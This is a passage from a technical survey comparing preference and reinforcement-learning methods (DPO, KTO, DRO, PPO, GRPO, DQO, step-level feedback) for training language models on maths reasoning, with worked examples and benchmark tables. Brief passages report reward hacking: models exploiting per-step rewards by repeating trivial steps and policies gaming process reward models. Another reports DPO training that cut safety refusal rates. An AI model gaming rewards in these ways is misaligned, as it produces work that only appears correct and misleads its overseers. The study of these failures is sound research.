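Each method has its own learning rate, so how hard it pushes on right answers relative to wrong ones matters more than the absolute size of either push. DPO and KTO push equally hard on both. The other methods that use wrong answers push three times as hard on right answers, because right answers are a third as common.

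The methods also differ in when they stop lowering W1's probability, which is 0.173 under the ideal policy. If it falls below that, DRO's error for W1 becomes positive and pushes it back up, and PPO's KL penalty has the same effect. DPO and KTO give W1 less weight as it becomes less likely, but the weight never changes sign, so they don't push the probability back up.

### Where the probability goes

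A step against an answer is an SFT step on that answer in reverse. A step against W1 lowers its logit by 0.55 units, and raises R's by 0.25 and W2's by 0.30. Although W2 is also wrong, it gains more than R because it was more likely before the step.

| | R | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| After a step against W1 | 0.326 | 0.263 | 0.411 |
| A model that favours W1 | 0.250 | 0.730 | 0.020 |
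| After a step against W2 | 0.174 | 0.822 | 0.004 |

In the last two rows, a step against one wrong answer makes the right answer less likely. W2 had little probability to redistribute, and W1's logit rose by 0.73 units while R's rose by only 0.25, so probability moved from R to W1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The most likely of the other answers always gains probability, and the effect gets stronger as the answer being pushed down gets less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers in online reinforcement learning.

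Online training partly protects against this. The model rarely samples an answer with a probability of 2%, so training rarely pushes such an answer down. If a step against W1 raises the probability of W2, the model will sample W2 more often, and training will soon push that down as well. A fixed dataset has neither safeguard, because its wrong answers stay in the data after they have become unlikely, and a wrong answer that was never in the data can gain probability without being corrected.

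### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

In these examples every answer has its own logit, so DPO can never make the preferred answer less likely. Each update raises that answer's logit, lowers the other answer's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. But several groups found in 2024 that both answers in a pair tend to become less likely during DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

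This happens because all the answers share one network. Suppose a model has an internal number that shifts the logits of three words in proportion to their positions on a scale of agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. The model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Never and 0.05 for Yes, and DPO trains it to prefer No to Never. Raising the number helps because it lowers the logit of No less than that of Never. After an increase of 2, No is 63 times as likely as Never, up from 8.5 times, so the loss has improved. But the probability of No has dropped to 0.24, while Yes has risen to 0.76.

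Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned the model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and versions of Yes were among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer Sure to Yes, probability moved towards Maybe, No and Never. Some cases were harmless. When they trained Llama to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

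The effect can defeat the purpose of safety training. Razin and colleagues took a set of unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each, labelled refusals as better, and trained on the pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. The answers weren't labelled for helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the drop.

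Their theory predicts that displacement will be worst for pairs of answers that look similar to the model. They measure this with a score called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, H_l is the same sum for the other answer, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which had been proposed earlier as an explanation, did not predict the effect.

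The best remedy in their safety experiment was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. A developer can get much of the benefit without computing the score by checking that each pair contains exactly one refusal.

Other papers look for ways to fix displacement in the training itself. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that it occurs on test prompts, not only on the training examples. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to training steps that push down rejected answers. These steps make errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, so the paper proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

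A preferred answer can also lose probability for a good reason. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if it wins fewer. An answer whose implicit reward is too high should therefore become less likely, even if it was preferred in a particular comparison.

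Maths makes the problem worse, because right and wrong solutions often share most of their steps. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients from the two answers in each pair. These gradients opposed each other much more on maths problems than on film reviews or dialogue, and on maths the gradients from wrong answers were also larger. An update against a wrong solution can therefore undo what the model has learned from a right one.

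Their remedy starts from an offline policy-gradient method that gives an answer less weight as it becomes less likely. This protection arrives late, after the shared steps have already lost probability. They instead set the weight by forecasting where the policy is going, with the logits

(1 + λ) · h − λ · h_ref

where h and h_ref are the logits of the policy and the reference model, and λ sets how far ahead the forecast looks. The change raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and by 1 to 2 points for two other models. Most of the benefit came from reducing the weight on wrong answers early.

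### Do wrong answers help?

Wrong answers contain information that right ones lack, because a solution in which a bad step leads to a wrong answer helps to show which steps to avoid. A check on the final answer will accept a solution with a useless or mistaken step in the middle, and training on that solution teaches the step too. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested this by inserting such steps into solutions that still reached the right answer. A model trained on them did worse than the model that had generated the solutions.

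In 2024, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math 7B and Llama 2 7B on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rejection sampling on the fine-tuned model's own solutions helped as much as doubling the number of problems. Adding wrong solutions helped as much as having eight times as many problems, but only when each wrong solution was cut off at the step where it went wrong. Ordinary DPO, which paired whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, did no better than SFT.

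Most of a wrong solution can be sound. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used SFT to train a model on 19,000 wrong solutions from a reasoning dataset. The model beat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 31.67% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), though it was 5–10% behind a model trained on right solutions to the same problems. The wrong solutions came from a strong reasoning model, so much of the gain probably came from learning to check work and try other approaches. Even so, a method that lowers the probability of every token in a wrong solution also discourages some good habits.

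The choice of wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model learned much more from near misses than from random mistakes, and it trains a second model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its wrong answers and another only on its right ones. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems. The first version received a reward of −1 for each wrong solution, and the second received +1 for each right one. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

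| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

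Training on wrong answers alone came within a point of PPO on MATH and kept the model's ability to find a solution when given many attempts. Training on right answers reduced that ability. The MATH results are more reliable than the AIME results, because AIME has only 30 problems and the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the gradient. Training against a wrong answer moves its probability to the alternatives that were already likely, while training towards a right answer takes probability from every alternative, including other right answers.

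That is true of a single sample but not of the average. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the total for right answers is the same as lowering the total for wrong ones. In the worked example, the average push on the logits of R, W1 and W2 is +0.1875, −0.1125 and −0.075 whether training uses only the right answers or only the wrong ones. The difference must come from which answers the model happens to sample and from taking several updates on each batch. When training uses only right answers, right solutions that appear in the batch gain at the expense of those that don't, which reduces variety over many rounds. When it uses only wrong answers, right solutions that don't appear gain instead.

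The method also needs a model that already has a reasonable chance of giving good answers. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on Qwen models, which are strong at maths. Performance declined after hundreds of updates, but also training on the right answers, at one-tenth weight, prevented the decline.

Learning from wrong answers may matter most on unfamiliar tasks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards preferred answers from its push away from rejected ones. It finds that the push away from rejected answers has no clear effect on data like the training set, but does shape the model's behaviour on other data later in training.

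### Ji and colleagues' comparison

Ji and colleagues used the same sampled answers to train with each method. They trained Gemma on problems from GSM8K and MATH, the same kinds it was tested on. They first fine-tuned their other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 4,096 long solutions from a larger reasoning model, then trained it on 8,919 harder, olympiad-level problems. The scores are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

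| Training | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.65 | 17.04 | 76.57 | 58.56 |
| SFT | 53.45 | 21.64 | | |
| Rejection sampling | 53.60 | 21.74 | 82.03 | 71.40 |
| DPO | 63.46 | 23.18 | 82.03 | 68.16 |
| KTO | 50.49 | 18.56 | 78.62 | 61.26 |
| DRO | 62.92 | 24.56 | 79.91 | 66.92 |

The ability to use wrong answers did not determine which method did best. On Gemma, DPO and DRO beat rejection sampling by 9 to 10 points on GSM8K. On Qwen, rejection sampling scored highest on MATH, 3 points ahead of DPO and 10 ahead of KTO. When Qwen sampled its answers instead of decoding greedily, rejection sampling's lead over DPO on MATH grew to 13 points. Rejection sampling also took about one hour to train, compared with eight for DPO and KTO and ten for DRO. On a third model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the four methods scored almost the same on MATH, from 57.5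 to 58.8.

Tuning may explain some of this. Ji and colleagues tried up to 30 combinations of settings for DRO and six for DPO, but gave KTO the settings they had chosen for DPO. KTO's learning rate was 10^−7 on Qwen and half that on Gemma. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 · 10^−6, 50 to 100 times higher. KTO's scores on Qwen stayed close to those of the untrained model, as one would expect if training had barely changed it.

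Rejection sampling on Qwen used a learning rate of 2 · 10^−5. The model had previously been trained on only a few thousand long solutions, so it may simply have needed more training to write them. Gemma had already had a full round of instruction training, so further training on its own solutions may have helped it less.

Oh and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the model. On average across their seven benchmarks, DPO beat SFT by 7.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 0.7 on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but lost to it by 0.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

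Ji and colleagues did not run PPO, so the "yes" entries for PPO in their table, for wrong answers and for unbalanced data, are based on how the method works rather than on their experiments.

### Questions with only wrong or only right answers

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 20 samples will all be wrong in 82% of cases. Likewise, if it nearly always solves a problem, the samples will usually all be right. The methods differ greatly in how they handle such problems at the start of training.

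| Method | All sampled answers wrong | All sampled answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Nothing | Raises them |
| DPO | Nothing, for lack of a pair | Nothing, for lack of a pair |
| KTO | Lowers them | Raises them |
| DRO and PPO | Lower them if V is above 0 | Raise them if V is below 1 |
| GRPO | Nothing | Nothing |

SFT isn't in this table because it doesn't need sampled answers. Ji and colleagues give it a "no" for unbalanced data, but SFT can learn from a problem the model always gets wrong if a person or a stronger model supplies a good solution.

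DPO also gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty, because Ji and colleagues formed every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer and then sampled the pairs at random. A problem with ten right answers out of 20 has 100 pairs, one with a single right answer has 19, and one with no right answers has none. In Gemma's MATH data, 93,314 pairs contained at most 28,295 different right answers, so each right answer appeared more than three times on average.

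DRO did not consistently beat DPO on the two datasets where most answers were wrong, which suggests that coping with unbalanced data was not decisive. With greedy decoding, DRO scored 1.4 points higher than DPO on MATH after training on Gemma's MATH data, but 1.2 points lower after training on Qwen's olympiad problems.

KTO has the most direct evidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from preference data with one desirable answer for every undesirable one and discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, which left most of the remaining prompts with only an undesirable answer. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to offset the imbalance, KTO still produced a better Llama 7B than DPO did with all the pairs. In a second test, they used KTO to train Mistral 7B on only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations. This cut the data by 72%, and the model's win rate against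 the human-written answers was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO on full pairs. The margin of error was nearly 4 points for each, so it is safer to say that KTO matched DPO.

These tests show that KTO can learn from a skewed dataset, but not that it learns much from a maths problem with no right answer in the data. An undesirable reply in a chat dataset is usually a passable one that somebody liked less than another, and the remaining desirable replies show the model what to do instead. Ji and colleagues' MATH data for Gemma had 4.3 wrong answers for every right one, so Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule would set λ_D between 4.3 and 6.5. Ji and colleagues don't mention adjusting λ_D, and KTO came last of the methods they tested.

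### What DRO and PPO learn when every answer is wrong

Suppose the data for the worked example contain W1 and W2 but not R. Both rewards are zero, so DRO's loss is zero whenever

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(−V(x)/β)

for the two wrong answers. R gets whatever probability is left. Many values of V satisfy this.

| V | R | W1 | W2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.144 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0 |
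| 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 0.477 | 0.711 | 0.173 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0 |

The data can't distinguish the ideal policy (fourth row) from one that has learned nothing or one that never gives the right answer. Without R, the data don't meet the coverage condition in Richemond and colleagues' proof.

DRO's result here depends on the value network. If the network has seen only this problem, it will predict a reward of zero and the policy will stay where it started. If it has learned from similar problems that a quarter of answers are right, it will start by predicting 0.25, and DRO will lower the probability of both wrong answers while V falls towards zero. Training will stop somewhere between the second and third rows, at a point that depends on the two learning rates. So the table's "yes" for DRO holds only if V carries over from other prompts. The example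 also makes DRO look better than it is, because R is the only answer that can gain the lost probability, whereas a real model has countless unseen answers, most of them also wrong.

An error in PPO's value model has a different effect, because PPO trains on the model's own samples. Suppose a problem is so hard that every answer the model could write is wrong, and the value model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.25. Each sampled answer then has an advantage of −0.25. V is only a baseline when the model trains on its own answers, so the resulting updates cancel over many samples, and the bad prediction adds noise but teaches the model nothing. The same is true of Zhu and colleagues' fixed reward of −1.

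PPO can learn from such a problem only through the value model's forecasts partway through an answer, and only when λ is below 1. If the value model has learned from other problems that a certain kind of step doesn't lead to a right answer, its forecast will drop after that step and PPO will discourage it. PPO's ability to learn from these problems therefore depends on generalisation from other prompts, as DRO's does, and on keeping λ below 1, although many developers of reasoning models raise it towards 1.

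### Remedies in online training

GRPO has no value model, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that its reward gradient is exactly zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If there is a KL penalty, the update then only pulls the model back towards the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this with 190 problems that a small Qwen model got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. When the researchers ran GRPO on these problems alone, the KL penalty dominated the updates and the model gained no ability.

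In ordinary training, groups with no right answer mostly make GRPO less efficient. If the model solves a problem occasionally, GRPO learns nothing from these groups but makes larger updates from the groups with a right answer. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its updates point in the same direction as PPO's on average. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures this inefficiency by the fraction of prompts whose answers receive different rewards, since GRPO can learn only from those prompts.

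*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of problems for which the model produces no right answer correlates strongly with worse performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This doesn't show how much harm these problems do, because a model that is weaker for any reason will fail completely on more problems.

Training stalls in the same way on problems that the model always gets right. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes how training stops making progress on a dataset that the model has mostly mastered, even if the model could still improve elsewhere. Harder problems are the obvious solution, as long as the model sometimes gets them right.

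*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several ways around this problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects uniform groups and samples again until the batch contains useful ones. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before generating answers. RL-ZVP keeps the uniform groups and computes their advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token. The first two use compute more efficiently, but they leave the model's hardest problems out of training until it happens to solve one.

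Other methods bring in a right answer from outside. *EmoGavel* (2026) trains a model to judge emotion by choosing between two options, and adds the correct choice to any group in which every answer is wrong. With four wrong answers, GRPO's usual formula would give the added answer an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Adding the right answer is easy when it is one of two labels, but a maths problem needs a full solution, because a final answer alone wouldn't show the model how to reach it.

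*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds full solutions from a stronger model, the teacher, to on-policy distillation. When all of the student's answers to a problem are wrong, the teacher's scores for the student's tokens are more negative than when all are right. These scores discourage the student's attempts without showing it a better one. The method therefore adds an SFT loss on the teacher's correct solutions, but only for problems where every answer is wrong. This has the same effect as giving every token the teacher wrote an advantage of +1. The student then has an example to follow, but exposure bias returns on its hardest problems.

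## Can the methods use feedback on single steps?

Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so it can avoid penalizing the correct steps in a wrong solution. Whether a method can use this feedback depends on whether it treats an answer as a single choice or a series of choices.

### One choice or many

In the simpler view, called a bandit problem, the model chooses a whole answer at once and gets one score for it. In the other view, writing is a Markov decision process, a series of choices that each start from a known state. The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the choice is the next token, y_t, and each choice can earn its own reward, r_t.

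Suppose each answer in the worked example has two steps. The reference model begins with a sound step half the time and a faulty one otherwise. After a sound step it finishes correctly half the time, and after a faulty one it never does, so it is still right 25% of the time. Write V*(s) for β · ln Z, with Z now summed over all the ways of finishing from state s. The ideal policy then satisfies an equation at every step:

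β · ln(π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

With β = 0.5, V* is 0.477 at the prompt, 0.717 after a sound step and 0 after a faulty one.

| Choice | π_ref | Right-hand side | π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound first step | 0.5 | +0.240 | 0.807 |
| Faulty first step | 0.5 | −0.477 | 0.193 |
| Right finish after a sound step | 0.5 | +0.283 | 0.881 |
| Wrong finish after a sound step | 0.5 | −0.717 | 0.119 |

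The policy is right 0.807 · 0.881 = 71.1% of the time, as before. If a wrong answer starts with a sound step, its two steps have values of +0.240 and −0.717. A bandit method uses only their sum, −0.477, which doesn't show that the first step should become more likely.

### Which methods can take a reward at each step?

PPO can use feedback on single steps because it already has a reward at every token to apply the KL penalty. A developer only has to add each step's score to the reward at that step's last token. However, *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual open-source versions of PPO put the reward model's whole score on the final token of the response.

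Paying for every sound step is risky, though. If each one earns 0.1, ten trivial but true statements are worth as much as a right answer, and models have learned to exploit such rewards by repeating trivial steps. A safer scheme pays for progress:

r'_t = r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Here Φ is any score for a partly written answer that is zero once the answer is finished. Over a whole answer, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the original reward minus Φ for the prompt. Since Φ for the prompt is the same for every answer, the ideal policy doesn't change. An empty step earns nothing, and a mistake loses what earlier steps gained.

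The other methods can't directly use a score for a single step. SFT gives every token the same weight, and rejection sampling keeps or discards whole answers. DPO, KTO and DRO combine the log-ratio of the whole answer with one label or score. A developer could add up the step scores, but as Ji and colleagues argue, the total no longer shows where the mistake was.

### DQO: an offline method with a value for every state

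Ji and colleagues designed direct Q-function optimisation (DQO) to fill this gap. A Q-function, Q(s_t, y_t), gives the total reward to expect after choosing a token in a given state, including future KL charges. For the ideal policy, Q* equals β · ln π* + V*, so a language model and a value network together already supply a Q-function. DQO needs no third network, and trains the two by squaring the difference between the two sides of the step-by-step equation:

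L = E[(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) − β · ln(π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)))²]

A Bellman equation links the value of one state to the value of the next, so this formula is a squared Bellman loss. If the whole answer counts as one action, the next state is the end, where V is zero, and the formula becomes DRO's loss.

The practical version of DQO makes two changes. The first replaces V(s_{t+1}) in the training target with a λ-return, because errors in V(s_{t+1}) would otherwise carry over directly into the target. λ works as it does in PPO's advantages, so at λ = 1 the return uses only the actual outcome.

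The second change corrects for training on answers written by the starting model, when V should describe what the current policy would achieve. DQO multiplies each answer's loss by an importance weight, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), capped at e (about 2.7). The weight also protects against lowering the probability of wrong answers too far, since an answer that has become a hundredth as likely has a hundredth of the weight.

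The table shows the results for Gemma with greedy decoding.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DRO | 62.92 | 24.56 |
| DQO | 64.51 | 24.90 |
| DQO with λ = 0.95 | 60.20 | 22.60 |
| DQO without importance weights | 58.68 | 21.96 |
| DQO with step scores | 65.04 | 25.22 |

DQO did better than DRO only when it used both λ = 1 and the importance weights. It did worse when either was missing, so treating each token as a choice did not improve results on its own. On Qwen, DQO scored 83.01 on GSM8K and 74.22 on MATH, which is 3.1 and 7.3 points above DRO. It beat rejection sampling by only 1.0 and 2.8 points, and took twelve hours to train, compared with one for rejection sampling.

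### What the value network sees

Ji and colleagues also looked at whether the value network could find mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, Carlos has 20 baseball cards, Matias has 6 fewer, and Jorge has as many as Matias. Gemma correctly lets x be the number that Jorge and Matias each have and y the number that Carlos has. It then writes x = y alongside the correct equation y = x + 6, finds a contradiction, and answers 0 instead of the correct total, 48.

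The table starts after the solution's opening heading. The first column of numbers comes from the trained value network. The other two columns are rough calculations of the error that DQO would use at the start of each part, without the KL penalties.

| Part of the solution | V before it | Error at λ = 0 | Error at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the problem | 0.60 | +0.07 | −0.60 |
| Heading | 0.67 | +0.13 | −0.67 |
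| Definitions of x and y | 0.80 | −0.13 | −0.80 |
| Equations, including x = y | 0.67 | −0.57 | −0.67 |
| Heading | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Derivation of a contradiction | 0.00 | +0.47 | 0.00 |
| Claim that there is no solution | 0.47 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| Final answer | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

V drops sharply at the mistake, which gets by far the largest penalty at λ = 0. At λ = 1, which gave the best results, the sound parts before the mistake get about the same penalty as the mistake itself. Only other answers that contain those parts and end correctly can offset this penalty. So the most accurate version of DQO makes little use of the value network's ability to locate errors, perhaps because the network's forecasts are too unreliable elsewhere. This example also comes from the training set, so the network may have partly memorised which answers were wrong.

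Ji and colleagues got explicit step scores by cutting each wrong answer into segments and having Gemma complete it 20 times from a cut. They started at the last cut and worked backward until at least one completion was right. They then counted every segment before that cut as correct and gave each a reward of 1/n, where n is the number of segments. A nine-segment answer could take up to 160 completions.

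The scores added only 0.53 points on GSM8K and 0.32 on MATH, or about 7 and 16 more problems solved. When the model sampled its answers instead, GSM8K rose by 0.55 points and MATH fell by 0.14, both less than the variation between samples. Better labels might have helped more, because a step could pass with just one lucky completion in 20. Still, Ji and colleagues' results give little reason to value the last column of their table.

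### Step-by-step versions of the other methods

The "no" entries in that column also have exceptions. Rejection sampling can use step feedback if the developer keeps only answers in which every step passes a check. Developers have already done this kind of filtering with process reward models, which score individual steps, according to *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

DPO needs no new loss at all, because a partial solution can be part of the prompt. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, use this to train on the first wrong step. They build each pair as follows:

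1. Sample solutions from the model and keep those with a wrong final answer.
2. Have a person or GPT-4 find the first wrong step.
3. Have the model continue from the steps before it until a continuation reaches the right answer, and take that continuation's first step as the preferred one.

In the baseball-card problem, the prompt would include everything up to the definitions of x and y. The rejected step would contain x = y, and the preferred one might give only y = x + 6 and y = 20. The correct steps are part of the prompt, so training doesn't lower their probability. Training on the model's own corrections worked better than training on GPT-4's, with a MATH score of 55.8% against 55.1%.

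*GPO* (2025) shows that if the preferred step is always the one with the higher advantage A under the reference model, step-by-step DPO has the same optimum as SFT with each step weighted by exp(A/β). *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a process reward model's scores for every step, not just the first wrong one.

Step-KTO adds a second KTO loss, which applies to each step's log-ratio and has its own reference point and a label of right or wrong for the step. Lin and colleagues got these labels by prompting Llama 3.1 70B with a reference solution. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues train offline without labels. They fit numerical values for single steps by least squares, as DQO does for tokens.

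The table compares training with and without step feedback. The Qwen results are from the full MATH test, and the Llama results are from a 500-problem subset.

| Model | Method | Before training | Whole answers only | With step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | DPO | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | DPO | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KTO | 53.4 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | KTO | 74.6 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
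| Llama 3.3 70B | KTO | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 |

Step feedback helped every time, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. A gain of 0.6 points on the 500-problem test is three problems. Some of the improvement may come from having a stronger model judge the steps. The largest gain went to the 8B Llama, whose steps a 70B model had judged, and the gains were smaller when the model being trained was as large as the judge.

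Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Lai and colleagues' step pairs, and it averaged 44.2% on seven maths benchmarks. DPO on whole answers that the model had written itself averaged 47.9%. Other models wrote the step pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step feedback, but it suggests that the source of the answers can matter more than how finely they are labelled. Oh and colleagues' reweighting method raised the score on the step pairs to 47.3%, probably because right and wrong steps still share many tokens.

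### Does DPO already assign credit to tokens?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that DPO is already a token-level method. When the step-by-step equation is summed over an answer, every intermediate V* cancels, leaving the total reward minus V* at the prompt. That term cancels between the two answers in a pair, as before, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. A policy that fits the preferences perfectly would therefore have the right log-ratio at every token, even though raters only compared whole answers.

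The algebra holds because a distribution over whole answers determines the probability of each token, but that distribution is hard to learn from limited data. In a single pair, DPO pushes every token of the losing answer down with the same weight. This push is cancelled exactly only for the opening words that both answers share. For the remaining tokens, the model has to learn from many pairs which ones made an answer worse.

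The researchers' evidence that DPO can identify which parts of a response are wrong is an edited summary. The edit changed a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position to $250,000 for a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave low implicit rewards to the altered words and scored the rest much as before. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the evidence qualitative, and a wrong salary is easier to spot than a bad step in a proof.

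Zhong and colleagues trained a model with DPO, then used its token-level rewards in PPO. This method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and needed only an eighth of the data to match it. The method changed both the source of the reward and when it was given, so the comparison doesn't show how much rewarding each token contributed.

### Is step feedback worth collecting?

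The case for feedback on single steps rests largely on *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, labeling each solution up to its first mistake. They used the labels to train a process reward model and compared it with an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is right. The process model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

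The process model was better at picking the right solution from many samples. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The process model also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of reward model on identical solutions. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found no such difference in final accuracy on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the smaller amount of step feedback in the earlier study.

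But Lightman and colleagues used both reward models to choose among sampled solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. Training is a more demanding test of a reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that the policy can game a process reward model just as it can game a learned judge of answers, a problem that automatic checks on final answers had removed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, where they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

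Step labels are also expensive because they need people, a stronger model or many sampled completions, whereas a program can check a final answer for almost nothing. Oh and colleagues note that online reinforcement learning with one score per answer is now the dominant way to train reasoning models. The fine-grained feedback that large developers had adopted by 2026 was mostly on-policy distillation, which doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a step.

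Step feedback is easier to justify when no program can check the result. An open-ended proof has no final answer to compare with a known solution, so *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps with the proof checker Lean and uses those labels to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. For agents, it is often unclear whether a single action was right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed attempt to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version for training.

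Lightman and colleagues also argued that step feedback is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome feedback can reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Lin and colleagues' results offer little support for this so far. They used another model to look for mistakes in the 8B model's solutions that had right final answers. Before training, 27.3% of these solutions had at least one mistake. After three rounds, the figure was 19.9% with Step-KTO and 21.1% with plain KTO, or about 63 and 64 flawed solutions.

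## Which method scores best when everything else is held equal?

Most papers that propose a method report that it beats the alternatives, and they can't all be right. Pooling their results doesn't show which method is best, because each paper uses its own models, data and benchmarks, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with.

Hyperparameter tuning alone can decide which method wins a comparison. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO using 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The best combination scored 295 Elo points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model. A researcher who picks a bad setting for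 DPO can therefore unintentionally make a rival method look good. Borrowing a setting from another project is also risky, because for the 8B and 14B models, the best setting on one preference dataset was the worst of nine on another. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst, on average. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) had already warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little.

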